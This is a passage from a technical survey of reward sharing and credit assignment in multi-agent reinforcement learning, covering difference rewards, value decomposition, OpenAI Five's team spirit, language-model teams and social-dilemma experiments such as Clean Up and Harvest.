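trials. When the agent learns from its own reward, $\sigma^2$ is 0.16 and 16 trials are enough. When it learns from the group's total, its action still makes a difference of 0.6, but every other agent adds a variance of 0.25, and the number of trials becomes $25n - 9$. Using the average instead of the total changes nothing, because dividing by $n$ shrinks the difference and the noise alike. For reward exchange in which agents keep a share $s$, the same calculation gives

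$$m = 16 + \frac{25}{n-1}\left(\frac{1-s}{s}\right)^2$$

| Agents | Trials needed, own reward only | Trials needed, half kept | Trials needed, team reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 41 | 41 |
| 5 | 16 | 23 | 116 |
| 10 | 16 | 19 | 241 |
| 100 | 16 | 17 | 2,491 |

With a team reward, the number of trials needed grows in proportion to the group's size. An agent that keeps half of its own reward needs almost no extra trials in a large group, because the half it receives from others is an average over many agents, whose fluctuations largely cancel out. In a group of ten, even an agent that keeps only a quarter, the threshold in the ten-player Prisoner's Dilemma above, needs 41 trials here instead of 241. Sharing only as much as cooperation requires may therefore also save a good deal of training.

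That saving applies to the effect of an agent's actions on its own reward. The agent learns how its actions affect the others only through the shared part of its reward, where each co-player's reward has a weight of $(1-s)/(n-1)$. In Clean Up, cleaning the river earns an agent no reward of its own, so its only incentive to clean comes from this weak, noisy and delayed part of the signal.

Bagnell and Ng proved that no algorithm can avoid the growth in the worst case if it sees only the group's total. They count possibilities. In a version of the problem where the right action always earns 1 and the wrong one 0, the average can take only $n+1$ values, so $m$ trials can produce at most $(n+1)^m$ different records. A deterministic algorithm therefore has at most that many policies it could end up with. But if a coin flip decides which action is right for each agent, the chance that any one policy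 is close to the best shrinks exponentially with $n$. The algorithm needs enough possible records to make up for this, which requires

$$m \ge \frac{0.32\,n + \ln(1/4)}{\ln(n+1)}$$

For a city with 100,000 traffic lights and one trial a day, the formula gives at least 2,780 days. (Bagnell and Ng speak of the order of 100,000 days, leaving out the constant and the logarithm.)

If the algorithm has access to each agent's local reward, the number of trials needs to grow only with the logarithm of $n$, because all agents can learn from the same trials. A larger group makes it more likely that some agent draws the wrong conclusion, but each agent's chance of doing so falls exponentially with the number of trials. The proof assumes that each agent directly influences only a few neighbours, that the algorithm is given a list of them, and that exploration covers every local situation often enough.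 The algorithm uses the local rewards to build an accurate model, but it still looks for the policy with the highest total reward for the group.

Agents that each maximise their own local reward are not guaranteed to learn the best policy for the team. Bagnell and Ng compared local and global rewards on a simulated ring of computers in which a machine is more likely to fail if its neighbour has failed. Learning was much faster with local rewards. In a social dilemma, however, local rewards lead quickly and reliably to defection. The remedies below therefore keep the team's objective and are designed to remove the noise from it.

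### Lazy agents

A team reward can also teach some agents to do very little. Suppose two agents share a reward and one learns the task first. The team now earns well, but the second agent still acts more or less at random, and its exploration mostly gets in the first agent's way. The second agent's reward is highest when it keeps clear, so it learns to do that. Sunehag and colleagues described this in 2017, and the survey by Sharma and colleagues lists such lazy agents among the main difficulties of centralized training, along with credit assignment.

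A lazy agent with a team reward gets less reward than it could, unlike a free-rider, which maximizes its individual reward by staying in the orchard while others clean. More sharing will not help the lazy agent, because it already shares everything. An idle agent is not always lazy in this sense. In Clean Up, where two cleaners are enough, a third agent that never touches the river may be doing the right thing. To tell whether an idle agent is lazy, one has to compare the group's reward with what it would be if the agent behaved differently.

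Team performance alone doesn't show which agent earned a shared reward. Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026), in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, trained two predators to chase two prey on a small grid, then replaced one predator at a time with a partner that moved at random. On a 5×5 grid, trained predators caught prey together more often than random ones in 20 of 24 combinations of training method and physical limits. But the pair gained more from hunting together than its members gained separately in only two of the 24. Two predators that each chased the nearest prey would produce much the same results.

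The study also tested a team reward on its own, by training the same independent learners first on their own rewards and then on their team's total. When all agents moved at equal speed on the 5×5 grid, episodes became 3.3 steps longer with the team reward. On an 8×8 grid, they became 4.9 to 10.9 steps shorter in five of six settings. The direction of these changes is hard to interpret because predators and prey switched to team rewards together, and a short episode can mean better hunting or worse escaping. The total is also larger than an individual reward, which changes the size of the learning updates. Still, the mixed result suggests that with two agents on a side, the noise from sharing need not decide the outcome, which fits the small numbers in the first row of the table above.

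### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

Around 2000, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed to give each agent the difference that it made. If $G$ is the group's total and $c_i$ is some fixed default action for agent $i$, such as doing nothing, the agent's difference reward is

$$D_i = G(a_i, \vec{a}_{-i}) - G(c_i, \vec{a}_{-i})$$

The second term doesn't depend on what agent $i$ did, so an action raises $D_i$ exactly when it raises the group's total, and the agent has the same incentives as under a team reward. But whatever the other agents contributed regardless of agent $i$ appears in both terms and cancels. In Bagnell and Ng's problem, if the default is to earn nothing, everything cancels except the agent's own reward, and the agent again needs 16 trials, whatever the group's size.

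Too Many Cooks in Prison, the three-player game in which exactly one agent should defect, shows what the subtraction does when agents do affect each other. With defection as the default, an agent that cooperates gets these difference rewards:

| The other two agents | Total if it cooperates | Total if it defects | Difference reward for cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 | 7 | −1 |
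| One cooperates | 7 | 5 | +2 |
| Neither cooperates | 5 | 0 | +5 |

A third cooperator learns that there is one cooperator too many, which it could not have learned from a team reward of 6. But it is still undecided which agent should defect. If all three are cooperating, each gets −1, and all three may switch to defection at once.

The second term can be hard to compute because it is the total in a world that did not happen. In a game with a payoff table, it can be looked up. In Clean Up, removing one cleaner changes how fast the apples grow, where the other agents walk and what they eat for the rest of the episode, so computing the term exactly requires another simulator run for each agent. Difference rewards also don't add up to what the group earned. Two cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma each make a difference of 2, for a sum of 4, while the group earns 6. This mismatch doesn't matter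 to a designer assigning rewards in a simulator, but it rules out difference rewards as a way to divide real money.

COMA, a 2018 algorithm whose name stands for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, replaces the second simulation with an estimate. It trains one central critic to predict the team's return $Q(s, \vec{a})$ from the state and all agents' actions. To judge agent $i$'s action, it holds the others' actions fixed and subtracts the average over what agent $i$ might have done instead:

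$$A_i = Q(s, \vec{a}) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid o_i)\, Q\big(s, (a_i', \vec{a}_{-i})\big)$$

Suppose an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates half of the time and its partner has just cooperated. The team's total is 6 if the agent cooperates and 4 if it defects, so the average is 5, and the agent learns from +1 or −1 instead of 6 or 4. If the partner defects, the totals are 4 and 2, and the agent again learns from +1 or −1, so the partner's choice no longer affects the reward the agent learns from.

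This depends on the critic's estimates being accurate for actions the agents have seldom tried. *TAR²* (Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues, 2025) adds that difference rewards and counterfactual critics work best with frequent feedback and do poorly when the reward is rare or late, because the critic then has little to learn from.

### Splitting the team's value into parts

Value decomposition assigns credit inside the estimate of value. Each agent has its own network, which gives a value $Q_i$ to each of its actions from its own observation. In value decomposition networks, or VDN, these values add up to the team's:

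$$Q_{\text{team}} = \sum_i Q_i(o_i, a_i)$$

The algorithm trains the sum to predict the team reward and uses the error to update every agent's network, so it learns each agent's part without anyone having measured it. After training, each agent takes the action with its own highest value and doesn't need the others' networks to act. QMIX, a later method, replaces the sum with a second network that can combine the values in more complicated ways, provided that the team's value never falls when one agent's value rises. This condition keeps the agents' separate choices consistent with the best joint choice.

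The Prisoner's Dilemma totals of 6, 4 and 2 split into such parts because each cooperator adds 2 whatever the other agent does. Some games have no such parts. In the Stag Hunt from the previous section, the total is 4 if both agents hunt, −1 if one does and 2 if neither does. Hunting is better than foraging if the partner hunts and worse if the partner forages, and no single value for hunting can express both. QMIX cannot express this either, because its condition requires an agent to rank its actions the same way whatever its partner does.

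When the agents' values must add up to the team's value, each agent's value for an action is in effect an average over its partner's actions, weighted by how often they occur in the data. If the partner hunts a fraction $p$ of the time, hunting is worth $4p - (1-p)$ on average and foraging $-p + 2(1-p)$, so the agent prefers hunting only when $p$ is above 0.375, the same threshold that Peysakhovich and Lerer's equally prosocial agents face. A team that starts out foraging therefore keeps foraging, even though the decomposition has divided the credit between the agents.

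A learner that stores a value for every joint action can either average over what its partner might do or take the joint action with the highest value. Atif and colleagues compared these two approaches in pairs of predators. On the small grid, with fast prey and no limit on stamina, taking the highest-valued joint action cut the time to capture from 40.8 steps to 23.7. On the larger grid it didn't help in any condition, and in 80% to 94% of the situations the pair met there, they had never tried the joint action with the highest value. A table of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, so most of its entries are soon based on no experience, which is the reason for splitting the value into parts.

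### Spreading a late reward over agents and steps

In many tasks, the team learns only at the end whether it has succeeded. The question is then both which agent deserves the credit and at which step it earned it. TAR², which is short for temporal-agent reward redistribution, splits the final reward $R$ of an episode among all agents and steps:

$$r_{i,t} = w^{\text{agent}}_{i,t} \; w^{\text{time}}_t \; R$$

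The time weights sum to one over the episode, and the agent weights sum to one at each step, so the pieces add up to $R$. If a football team scores for a reward of 1, the step with a decisive pass might get a time weight of 0.2 and the passer an agent weight of 0.7, so the passer receives 0.14 for that step.

A neural network learns the weights. It takes the whole episode as input, including the outcome, and is trained to predict the final reward as a sum of individual pieces. It estimates each agent's contribution by approximating the Shapley value, a concept from cooperative game theory that averages what an agent adds across the groups it could have joined. The network is also trained to predict each agent's action from the network's internal summary of the episode, which pushes it to retain information about which agent took which action.

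Kapoor and colleagues tested TAR² on three tasks in a football simulator and three in a simplified version of the combat game StarCraft, and held back all rewards until the end of each episode. On all six tasks, TAR² learned faster and reached higher rewards than earlier redistribution methods. Agents trained with the reward split equally over all agents and steps stopped improving early. In the football tasks, TAR² matched or beat agents that received hand-designed rewards at every step. Learning was slower or less stable when the researchers removed the side task, the information about how the episode ended, or the rule that the pieces add up. They measured performance by reward, not win rate.

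They also claim that redistribution leaves the best policies unchanged, but this isn't guaranteed. The claim rests on potential-based shaping, a classic result about extra rewards of the form $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state. Such rewards cancel over an episode, apart from its start and end, so an agent cannot gain by collecting them. Weights that sum to one don't guarantee this form. Suppose an agent learns from the team's reward plus its own share, and one policy earns the team 10 with a fifth credited to the agent, while another earns 9 with half credited to it. The agent's totals are 12 and 13.5, so it prefers the policy that is worse for the team. Whether trained weights ever create this preference depends on what the network learns. Redistribution did no visible harm in the experiments on those six tasks.

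### Help that nobody sees

Credit is especially hard to assign when an agent helps by doing something the others never observe. Malenfant and Richards (2025), in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, built a small grid world to study this. Two agents each have a locked door and get a reward for opening it. If both doors open, each agent also gets a larger collective reward, equal to the sum of the individual ones. There is only one key, so the agent that finds it first must open its own door and then drop the key for the other, which sees only the nine squares around itself. An agent that finds the key cannot know whether the other left it there or never had it.

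An agent loses nothing by dropping the key after using it, and both agents gain if the second door opens, so this is not a social dilemma. The task is also tiny, with six actions and at most 150 steps. Yet Malenfant and Richards found that every algorithm they tried learned to earn the collective reward *less* often than agents acting at random. They ran each algorithm ten times, with 10,000 episodes in each of 32 parallel copies of the world. Agents trained with COMA, VDN, QMIX or the related method QTRAN practically stopped dropping the key and often failed to open even one door. Agents trained with some other methods, including independent learning and a method with a central critic, learned to open their own doors but then kept the key.

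An agent's early experience explains much of this. While acting at random, it often drops the key before reaching its own door and loses a reward it could have had. Even when it drops the key at the right moment, it gets nothing for doing so unless its partner has already learned to find keys and open doors. Dropping the key therefore looks harmful or pointless to the agent for a long time, and when the collective reward does arrive, it comes many steps after the drop. Malenfant and Richards suspect that the methods with a shared value estimate did worst because that estimate mixed together rewards and failures from both agents.

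Telling the agents whether they held the key and whether their door was open did not help. Telling them their own last action helped only independent agents trained by a plain policy gradient method with a critic. With this information and a memory, these agents could connect the collective reward with having dropped the key earlier, and they succeeded much more often than chance, though results varied widely between runs. The specialised multi-agent methods still failed. Malenfant and Richards reduced the variation between runs with a correction to the learning rule that accounts for how the collective reward depends on the partner's changing policy. The correction does not require access to the partner's network, but it does require knowing which part of the reward is individual and which is collective.

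This is a narrow test, with two agents and one hidden act. It matters here because a collective reward gave both agents the right incentive from the start. Clean Up has a somewhat similar problem, since an agent in the orchard rarely sees who has been at the river.

### Shares that change during training

If individual rewards are easier to learn from and the team's reward is what the designer wants, one can start with the first and move towards the second. OpenAI did this with OpenAI Five, a system that played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes fight over a map, and that faced the world champions in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines "team spirit" as a number $\tau$ between 0 and 1. If hero $i$ earns $\rho_i$ and the team's average is $\bar{\rho}$, the hero learns from

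$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar{\rho}$$

This is reward exchange in different notation. The average includes the hero's own reward, so in a team of five each hero keeps a share $s = 1 - \tfrac{4}{5}\tau$ of its own reward.

OpenAI trained the system twice. The first run took ten months, with many changes along the way. For the second, called Rerun, the researchers fixed a simpler schedule in advance:

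| Stage of Rerun | Team spirit | Share of own reward kept | Share of each teammate's reward received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| From iteration 15,000, about day 13 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Planned for later | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

They phased in the change over a day or two. Rerun matched the first system's skill before the last stage and never got to it, so it reached that level without the full team reward that the first system had used.

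The researchers started with a low team spirit because of the noise. A hero first has to learn to fight and collect gold, and it learns this faster when its reward reflects its own fights and gold. They checked this in short training runs with different fixed values. A team spirit of 0 gave the fastest progress at the very beginning, but 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it, and 0.5 reached middling skill fastest. They expected 1.0 to be best late in training because it matches the team's goal, but these runs were too short to test that. They also briefly tried picking the team spirit at random for each game and telling the agents its value, but stopped because it did not seem to help.

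Even at $\tau = 0$, the heroes shared some rewards. Winning the game or destroying a tower rewarded every hero on the team, while gold, experience and a hero's own death counted only for that hero. Team spirit controlled only how much the heroes shared these individual rewards. The five heroes also ran copies of the same network, so anything one hero learned was available to all five. This makes a lazy agent less likely than in a team with separate networks.

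The order of changes during training could matter. In Rerun, use of an item called the Divine Rapier coincided with falling skill, and training recovered when the researchers banned it. The first run had coped with the item, and the researchers hypothesize that this was because they had added it only after raising team spirit to 1.

OpenAI's schedule came from human judgement. In Tilbury and Radke (2025), in *Dynamic Reward Sharing to Enhance Learning in the Context of Multiagent Teams*, the agents adjust their own shares. Each agent divides its reward $r_i$ into a part $\psi_i$ that it keeps, a part $\phi_i$ that it pays into a pot for its small team and a part $\omega_i$ for a pot that everyone shares. The three parts sum to one. Each agent then draws from a pot in proportion to the fraction it committed:

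$$R_i = \psi_i r_i + \frac{\phi_i}{\sum_{j \in T} \phi_j}\sum_{j \in T}\phi_j r_j + \frac{\omega_i}{\sum_j \omega_j}\sum_j \omega_j r_j$$

Here $T$ is the agent's team, and the last two sums run over the whole population. The pots distribute exactly what goes in, so the formula transfers reward between agents without changing the total. If every agent sets $\omega_i = 1$, the formula becomes the team average.

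Each agent has two policies. One acts in the environment at every step. The other chooses new values for the three parts every 96 episodes and learns from the average reward, after sharing, that follows. In Clean Up with six agents in three pairs, Tilbury and Radke started all agents with full sharing. Over 340 million steps, these agents collected 34.2% more reward than agents that kept full sharing throughout. They collected slightly less than agents that always shared only within their pair, but their rewards were more equal. New agents trained from scratch with the learned shares held fixed collected the most, slightly more than the fixed pairs, and their rewards were again more equal. At least in this environment, training with the final shares therefore worked better than training while the shares were still changing.

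An agent choosing its own share can also have a reason to hold back. For each unit it commits, the common pot returns the weighted average of what the contributors earn. An agent that earns more than this average loses by taking part, while an agent that only cleans, and so earns nothing, gains by committing everything. If agents followed only their immediate self-interest, the only ones left in the pot would be those with no reward to share. The gains in Clean Up suggest that learning stopped short of this outcome, perhaps because agents that share also change how the others behave.

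### Teams of language models

Since 2025, researchers have trained teams of language models, the systems behind chatbots, on common rewards too. One developer controls all the models and can read every reward, so sharing itself is easy, unlike among agents with separate owners. Assigning credit isn't. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Collaboration With Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, adapted a standard method for training single models and called the result MAGRPO. The models work on the same task several times, for instance each writing part of a program, and every joint attempt $k$ gets one reward $R_k$. The update then compares each attempt with the average of all $K$:

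$$A_k = R_k - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} R_j$$

Every model receives the same $A_k$ for everything it wrote in that attempt. Suppose four attempts earn 1, 1, 0 and 0. Each successful attempt counts as +0.5 for both models, even if the first model wrote a working program and ignored what the second supplied. Over many attempts this credit averages out, because unused text appears in failures as often as in successes. Until then, it adds the same kind of noise as the team reward. If the first model keeps ignoring the second, nothing the second writes affects the reward, so training doesn't consistently push the second model to improve.

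*MAPoRL* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) instead has several models each answer a question and then discuss it over several rounds. A separate verifier scores the answers and adds incentives for discussion that corrects or persuades, so each model gets some reward for its effect on the others. Park and colleagues report that training the models together improved their joint answers, while training them one at a time was not enough to make them collaborate well.

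*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning: From Lazy Agents to Deliberation* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also reports lazy agents, in pairs where one model plans and monitors while the other carries out the reasoning. After training, one of the two often did nearly all the work. Zhang and colleagues trace this partly to the training objective, which averages over the turns of a conversation and so favours short exchanges in which one model hardly takes part. To counter this, they measure how much each turn influences what follows and reward the influential turns. They also let the reasoning model discard earlier text and start again, because a more active partner can also mislead it.

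Another solution is to train only one agent. Kimi K2.5, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, can act as a coordinator that splits a task among as many as 100 helpers working in parallel. Moonshot trained the coordinator and kept the helpers fixed, citing the difficulty of assigning credit as one reason. The coordinator's training treats the helpers' answers as observations, and the final reward trains only the decisions about what to delegate. Early in training, Moonshot also rewarded the coordinator for using helpers in parallel, because it otherwise tended to do everything itself in sequence. Moonshot gradually removed this extra reward later, much as OpenAI had gradually increased team spirit. The company reports that the arrangement finished tasks up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. Fixed helpers cannot become lazy through training, but they also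 cannot learn to work better with the coordinator. When a task fails, the reward still doesn't show whether the instructions or the helper's work was at fault.

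## Experiments in simulated social dilemmas

Sharing more of the reward strengthens an agent's incentive to cooperate but makes its learning signal noisier. Researchers measure the net effect by training groups of agents under different sharing rules and comparing the rewards the groups collect.

### Measuring the self-interest level

In 2025, Willis and colleagues tried to measure $s^*$, the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while the group still learns to cooperate. They first let agents settle into selfish behaviour, then made them share more and more of their reward. If agents abandon selfish habits they have already learned, the selfish outcome is probably no longer an equilibrium.

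Each agent had its own network and learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits how far one update can change a policy. The researchers began training with a single agent and added others one at a time, without reward sharing, until the group was complete. They then lowered the share of its own reward that each agent kept in nine steps. At the first step, an agent's own reward counted 20 times as much as any one co-player's. At the last, all rewards counted equally, so every agent received the team reward. For seven agents, the share kept fell from 0.77 to 0.14. Each stage lasted 18 million environment steps, and the researchers repeated the procedure with five random seeds.

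In Commons Harvest, the dilemma appeared in groups of five or more agents, which quickly ate all the apples so that none grew back. Groups of up to four kept the apples growing. Picking too much becomes more tempting in a larger group because each agent bears a smaller part of the later loss.

The table shows the group's total reward around the threshold, averaged over the five runs, with standard deviations in parentheses.

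| Share kept | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 295 (171) | 3,646 (416) |
| 0.29 | 540 (45) | 4,173 (374) |
| 0.25 | 510 (48) | 4,613 (439) |
| 0.22 | 524 (30) | 4,289 (674) |

In Commons Harvest, the total nearly doubles when the share each agent keeps falls from 0.33 to 0.29. All five runs have recovered by then, so their results vary much less. Willis and colleagues defined the threshold $s^*$ as the largest share whose average was not statistically worse than the best average. It lies between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up, so agents can keep about twice the share they would get under a team reward.

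The estimate for Clean Up is less certain. The difference between 0.29 and 0.25 had a p-value of 0.06, which is significant at the researchers' cut-off of 0.1 but not at the more common 0.05. With the 0.05 cut-off, both games would have the same estimate.

Full cooperation here means the best result the learners reached, which can be well below the best possible. In Commons Harvest, seven agents that shared rewards together collected less than one agent did alone. With a team reward, all seven would have gained if one had followed the single agent's policy and the other six had stood still in an empty corner.

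In recordings from Clean Up before sharing, three agents cleaned the river at the start of an episode, left when apples appeared and came back only once pollution had stopped the apples from growing. After training with reward exchange, one of the three cleaned full-time and never picked an apple. Such an agent would get nothing without sharing, but at a share of 0.25 it receives one eighth of the reward from every apple the others eat. If the group collects the average total of 4,613 and the other six harvest equally, the cleaner ends with about 577 and each harvester with about 673.

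To confirm that both games are social dilemmas, the researchers also mixed agents from selfish and cooperative runs in varying numbers. In Commons Harvest, a selfish agent always earned more than a cooperative one would have in its place, while the group earned more with each additional cooperator. Clean Up was also a social dilemma. The group's total reward jumped when the number of cooperators rose from one to two, because a single agent cannot clean fast enough to reduce the pollution.

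A third game, Externality Mushrooms, failed this check. Its five agents can eat red mushrooms, which give 1 to the eater, green ones, which give 2 split among everyone, or blue ones, which give 3 split among everyone else. Red gives the eater the most immediately, but eating a mushroom makes more of that colour grow, so an agent that eats green also benefits later when others eat the new green ones. Selfish agents therefore do well with green, and sharing rewards slightly lowered the total. Agents that started in a full group never learned to eat green and ate almost only red, a learning problem that more sharing could not solve. Agents that started alone did learn it, because a green mushroom gives a lone agent the full 2.

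### Why keeping more than a team reward might help

Willis and colleagues then trained seven agents together without the gradual steps, starting from policies that had only played alone. Selfish agents failed to cooperate in either game. Agents with a team reward succeeded, and agents that kept a little more than $s^*$ also succeeded, but more slowly. In both games, the groups that kept exactly $s^*$ collected the most.

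Willis and colleagues suggest that agents which keep more of their own reward can more easily tell what their own actions achieved, and are less likely to become lazy. They did not test this explanation. The trial counts for Bagnell and Ng's test problem are consistent with it, but agents in that problem don't affect one another. A direct test would be to use the same method to remove noise from the reward in both kinds of group, and check whether the groups trained on the team reward catch up with those whose agents keep more of their own.

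In a similar earlier experiment, Ivanov, Egorov and Shpilman (2021, *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments*) gave each agent two value estimates, one for its own future reward and one for the group's. They trained the group estimate with QMIX or COMA, the credit assignment methods described above, and each agent acted on a weighted average of the two estimates. In Harvest with five agents, the number of apples gathered per episode rose steadily with the weight on the group estimate, from about 200 for selfish agents to more than 800 with full sharing.

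This fits the idea that a team reward is worse only because it is noisy. However, the simplest method did best in Ivanov and colleagues' Harvest experiments. Its agents learned separately from the sum of everyone's rewards, with no help in assigning credit. The smaller group may have made the noise easier to cope with.

The result was different in their second game, Eldorado, where two agents gather food and water to stay alive and can attack each other to steal supplies. When actor-critic agents optimized only the group's total, one took nearly all the resources and survived while the other kept dying. When each agent weighted its own value and the group's equally, both learned to survive. Agents trained with QMIX did not have this problem, and they performed worse when made more selfish. The researchers repeated each experiment only three times, but the results are enough to show that partial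 sharing isn't always best, even within one study.

### Social value orientation

Reward exchange gives an agent reward for every unit of reward that others gain. Social value orientation instead sets a target for how the agent's reward should compare with theirs. The term comes from social psychology, where it describes how a person tends to divide resources between themselves and others, as Madhushani, McKee and colleagues explain in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023).

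For learning agents, the comparison takes the form of an angle. If agent $i$ receives $r_i$ and the others receive $\bar{r}_{-i}$ on average, its current angle is

$$\theta_i = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar{r}_{-i}}{r_i}\right)$$

The angle is 0° when the agent gets everything, 45° when it gets as much as the others and 90° when it gets nothing. Each agent has a fixed target $\theta_i^*$ and learns from

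$$r_i' = r_i - w\,\lvert\theta_i^* - \theta_i\rvert$$

where the weight $w$ sets how much the distance from the target counts.

The choice of target affects whether an agent will start cooperating, as the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section shows. An agent with a target of 45° wants equality. If it cooperates with a cooperator, it gets 3 and no penalty. If it defects, it gets 4 but ends up 45° from its target, so with angles in radians it learns from $4 - 0.79w$. Mutual cooperation is therefore stable once $w$ exceeds about 1.3. Against a defector, though, cooperating gives $-0.79w$ and defecting gives 1, so no weight makes it worthwhile to cooperate first, and cooperation may never start. For a strongly altruistic agent with a target of 75°, cooperation is the best reply to either action once $w$ exceeds about 3.8, so it will cooperate first.

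Because the angle depends only on a ratio, it is the same whether everyone earns 1 or everyone earns 10. An agent with a 45° target gets no bonus for making the whole group richer, beyond its own earnings.

Xiang and colleagues compared this form of sharing with several alternatives in 2023. They trained groups of five agents for up to one million steps in Clean Up and Harvest, with these kinds of agent:

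| Kind of agent | What it learns from |
|---|---|
| Independent | Its own reward |
| Shared network | Experience pooled from all agents |
| Curious (two versions) | Its own reward, plus a bonus when it predicts its next observation or reward badly |
| Socially influential | Its own reward, plus a bonus for affecting what visible agents do |
| Social value orientation | Its own reward, minus the penalty above |

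They trained one set of groups in which all five agents had the same target and another in which targets varied around an average.

In Clean Up, groups with varied targets collected the most by a large margin. Groups with one common target and groups with a shared network also beat the other methods, and independent agents did worst. Curiosity and social influence helped only slightly. In the best groups, three agents mainly cleaned and two mainly ate. The curious groups divided the work in the same way, but their agents were worse at both jobs.

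Harvest showed no such gap. Groups with one common target did best, but most methods performed about equally well, and the shared network was clearly worse. The best average target for varied groups was 75° in Clean Up and 15° in Harvest. The best target may have been so much more altruistic in Clean Up because somebody has to give up harvesting altogether to clean the river. A designer who tuned the targets for one environment would have to retune them for another.

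In Clean Up, the comparison between groups with varied targets and groups with a common target is hard to interpret. The best varied groups had an average target of 75° and the best common-target groups had a target of 30°, so the groups differed in average altruism as well as in the variety of their targets.

Xiang and colleagues rightly call their results preliminary. They saved each group every 5,000 steps and reported the version that did best on the test episodes, which favours methods whose scores fluctuate. The best varied group in Clean Up had trained for only 222,000 steps, whereas Willis and colleagues trained their agents for 18 million steps at every stage. The experiment shows which methods learn quickly, but methods that looked weak might have caught up with more training.

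*Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) also supports mixing orientations. It introduced the method to reinforcement learning and tested it in two mixed-motive Markov games. Agents from mixed groups behaved in more varied ways than agents from uniform groups, and their policies performed better and generalized more widely. These advantages matter most when agents later meet partners they did not train with.

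### Letting agents learn the weights

Having to search for the right share or angle in every new world is a practical drawback. Tilbury and Radke's agents adjusted their own shares every 96 episodes. In *Learning to Share in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), agents can change their shares at every step.

Each agent again has two policies. The upper policy takes the agent's observation and sets the fraction of the current reward that goes to each recipient. The lower policy selects the agent's action in the environment. Both learn from the agent's reward after all transfers, including those it receives from others, and training updates them in turn. Each agent learns its own upper policy, and together these approximate the joint policy that a central planner would have to learn.

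This could let an agent share much of its reward while others work on its behalf and keep its reward at other times, but the agent would have much more to learn. Willis and colleagues argue against transfers at the level of single actions because a strategy then has to specify transfers for every combination of actions in every state. A fixed share requires only one decision before the game starts.

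Gemp, Duéñez-Guzmán and McKee (2020), in *D3C*, derived an upper limit on the price of anarchy, the measure of inefficiency introduced above for congestion games. Agents can estimate this limit with little computation while they learn, and each agent changes how it mixes others' rewards with its own to lower the limit. Where rewards vary smoothly with the agents' choices, the rule resembles "win-stay, lose-shift", in which a player repeats what went well and changes what went badly. In most reinforcement learning problems, rewards don't vary smoothly, so the agents instead try small random changes to the mixture and move towards those that help.

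Gemp and colleagues tested reward sharing in a prisoner's dilemma, several more complex environments and a traffic network with Braess's paradox, where an extra road slows every journey because each driver's quickest route delays the others. They report better outcomes for the group and for each agent, although an agent might still gain by keeping its whole reward while the others share.

### Who gets the apples

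Most of these experiments judge a group by its total reward, which does not measure how that reward is divided. Ivanov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small game in which two agents can cooperate for 10 each, but one of them can instead sacrifice itself, getting 0 while its partner gets 21. An agent that maximizes only the total chooses the sacrifice, giving up 10 to raise the total by 1. Their agents did this when they put nearly all the weight on the group's reward, but cooperated at intermediate weights. In Harvest, too, full sharing produced the most apples and the least equal division of them.

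One way to avoid this is to change the group's objective. Ivanov and colleagues tried maximizing the reward of the worst-off agent. In Harvest, the agents then collected slightly fewer apples but divided them much more evenly. The method only worked when they compared long-run rewards. Requiring equality at each step is too strict, because agents rarely eat an apple at the same moment.

Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, replaced rewards by their logarithms. If $V_j$ is the return that agent $j$ can expect, agent $i$ maximizes

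$$\log V_i + \alpha\sum_{j\neq i}\log V_j$$

Taking logarithms makes the same gain count for more when it goes to an agent that has little. If $\alpha = 1$, two agents would prefer 4 each to a split of 13 and 1, even though the total is smaller.

In Clean Up with seven agents, however, groups with this objective also collected more apples in total, about 120 per episode, and divided them fairly evenly. Groups that maximized the plain sum levelled off near 40. In those groups, only two agents learned to harvest, and the rest cleaned or did nothing. Their Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents receive the same amount and approaches 1 when one agent receives everything, was close to 0.8.

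Xu and colleagues attribute this to the team reward, which agents receive no matter what they do. They also varied $\alpha$ and found that 0.7 gave the most apples, while 1, where all agents have the same objective, gave the fewest. This agrees with Willis and colleagues that full sharing can be too much. But each episode lasted only 100 steps, and training lasted only 300,000, less than 2% of one stage in the 2025 experiments. Agents with a plain team reward may just have needed more training.

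The logarithm also makes agents wary of being exploited. To apply it to the Prisoner's Dilemma, one has to raise the payoffs above zero, for instance by adding 1 to each. Mutual cooperation is then stable from $\alpha = 0.16$, but cooperating with a defector pays only from 0.76. (Adding a different constant changes both values, while $s^*$ stays the same.)

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, separated altruism from fairness so that they could adjust each on its own. For two agents with returns $R_{\text{self}}$ and $R_{\text{other}}$, they used

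$$u = \left(a R_{\text{self}}^{\,\rho} + (1-a) R_{\text{other}}^{\,\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Here $a$ is the weight on the agent's own return and $\rho$ controls the concern for equality. At $\rho = 1$ the formula is an ordinary weighted average, and lower values of $\rho$ penalize uneven splits more. The Clean Up experiments used $a = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.2$. With these settings, an agent that gets 0 while its partner gets 10 values the outcome at 1.7. With $\rho = 1$ it would value the same outcome at 7 and prefer it to 4 each.

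They trained two agents for 50,000 episodes, in a version of Clean Up where every attempt to clean failed half of the time, and repeated this ten times:

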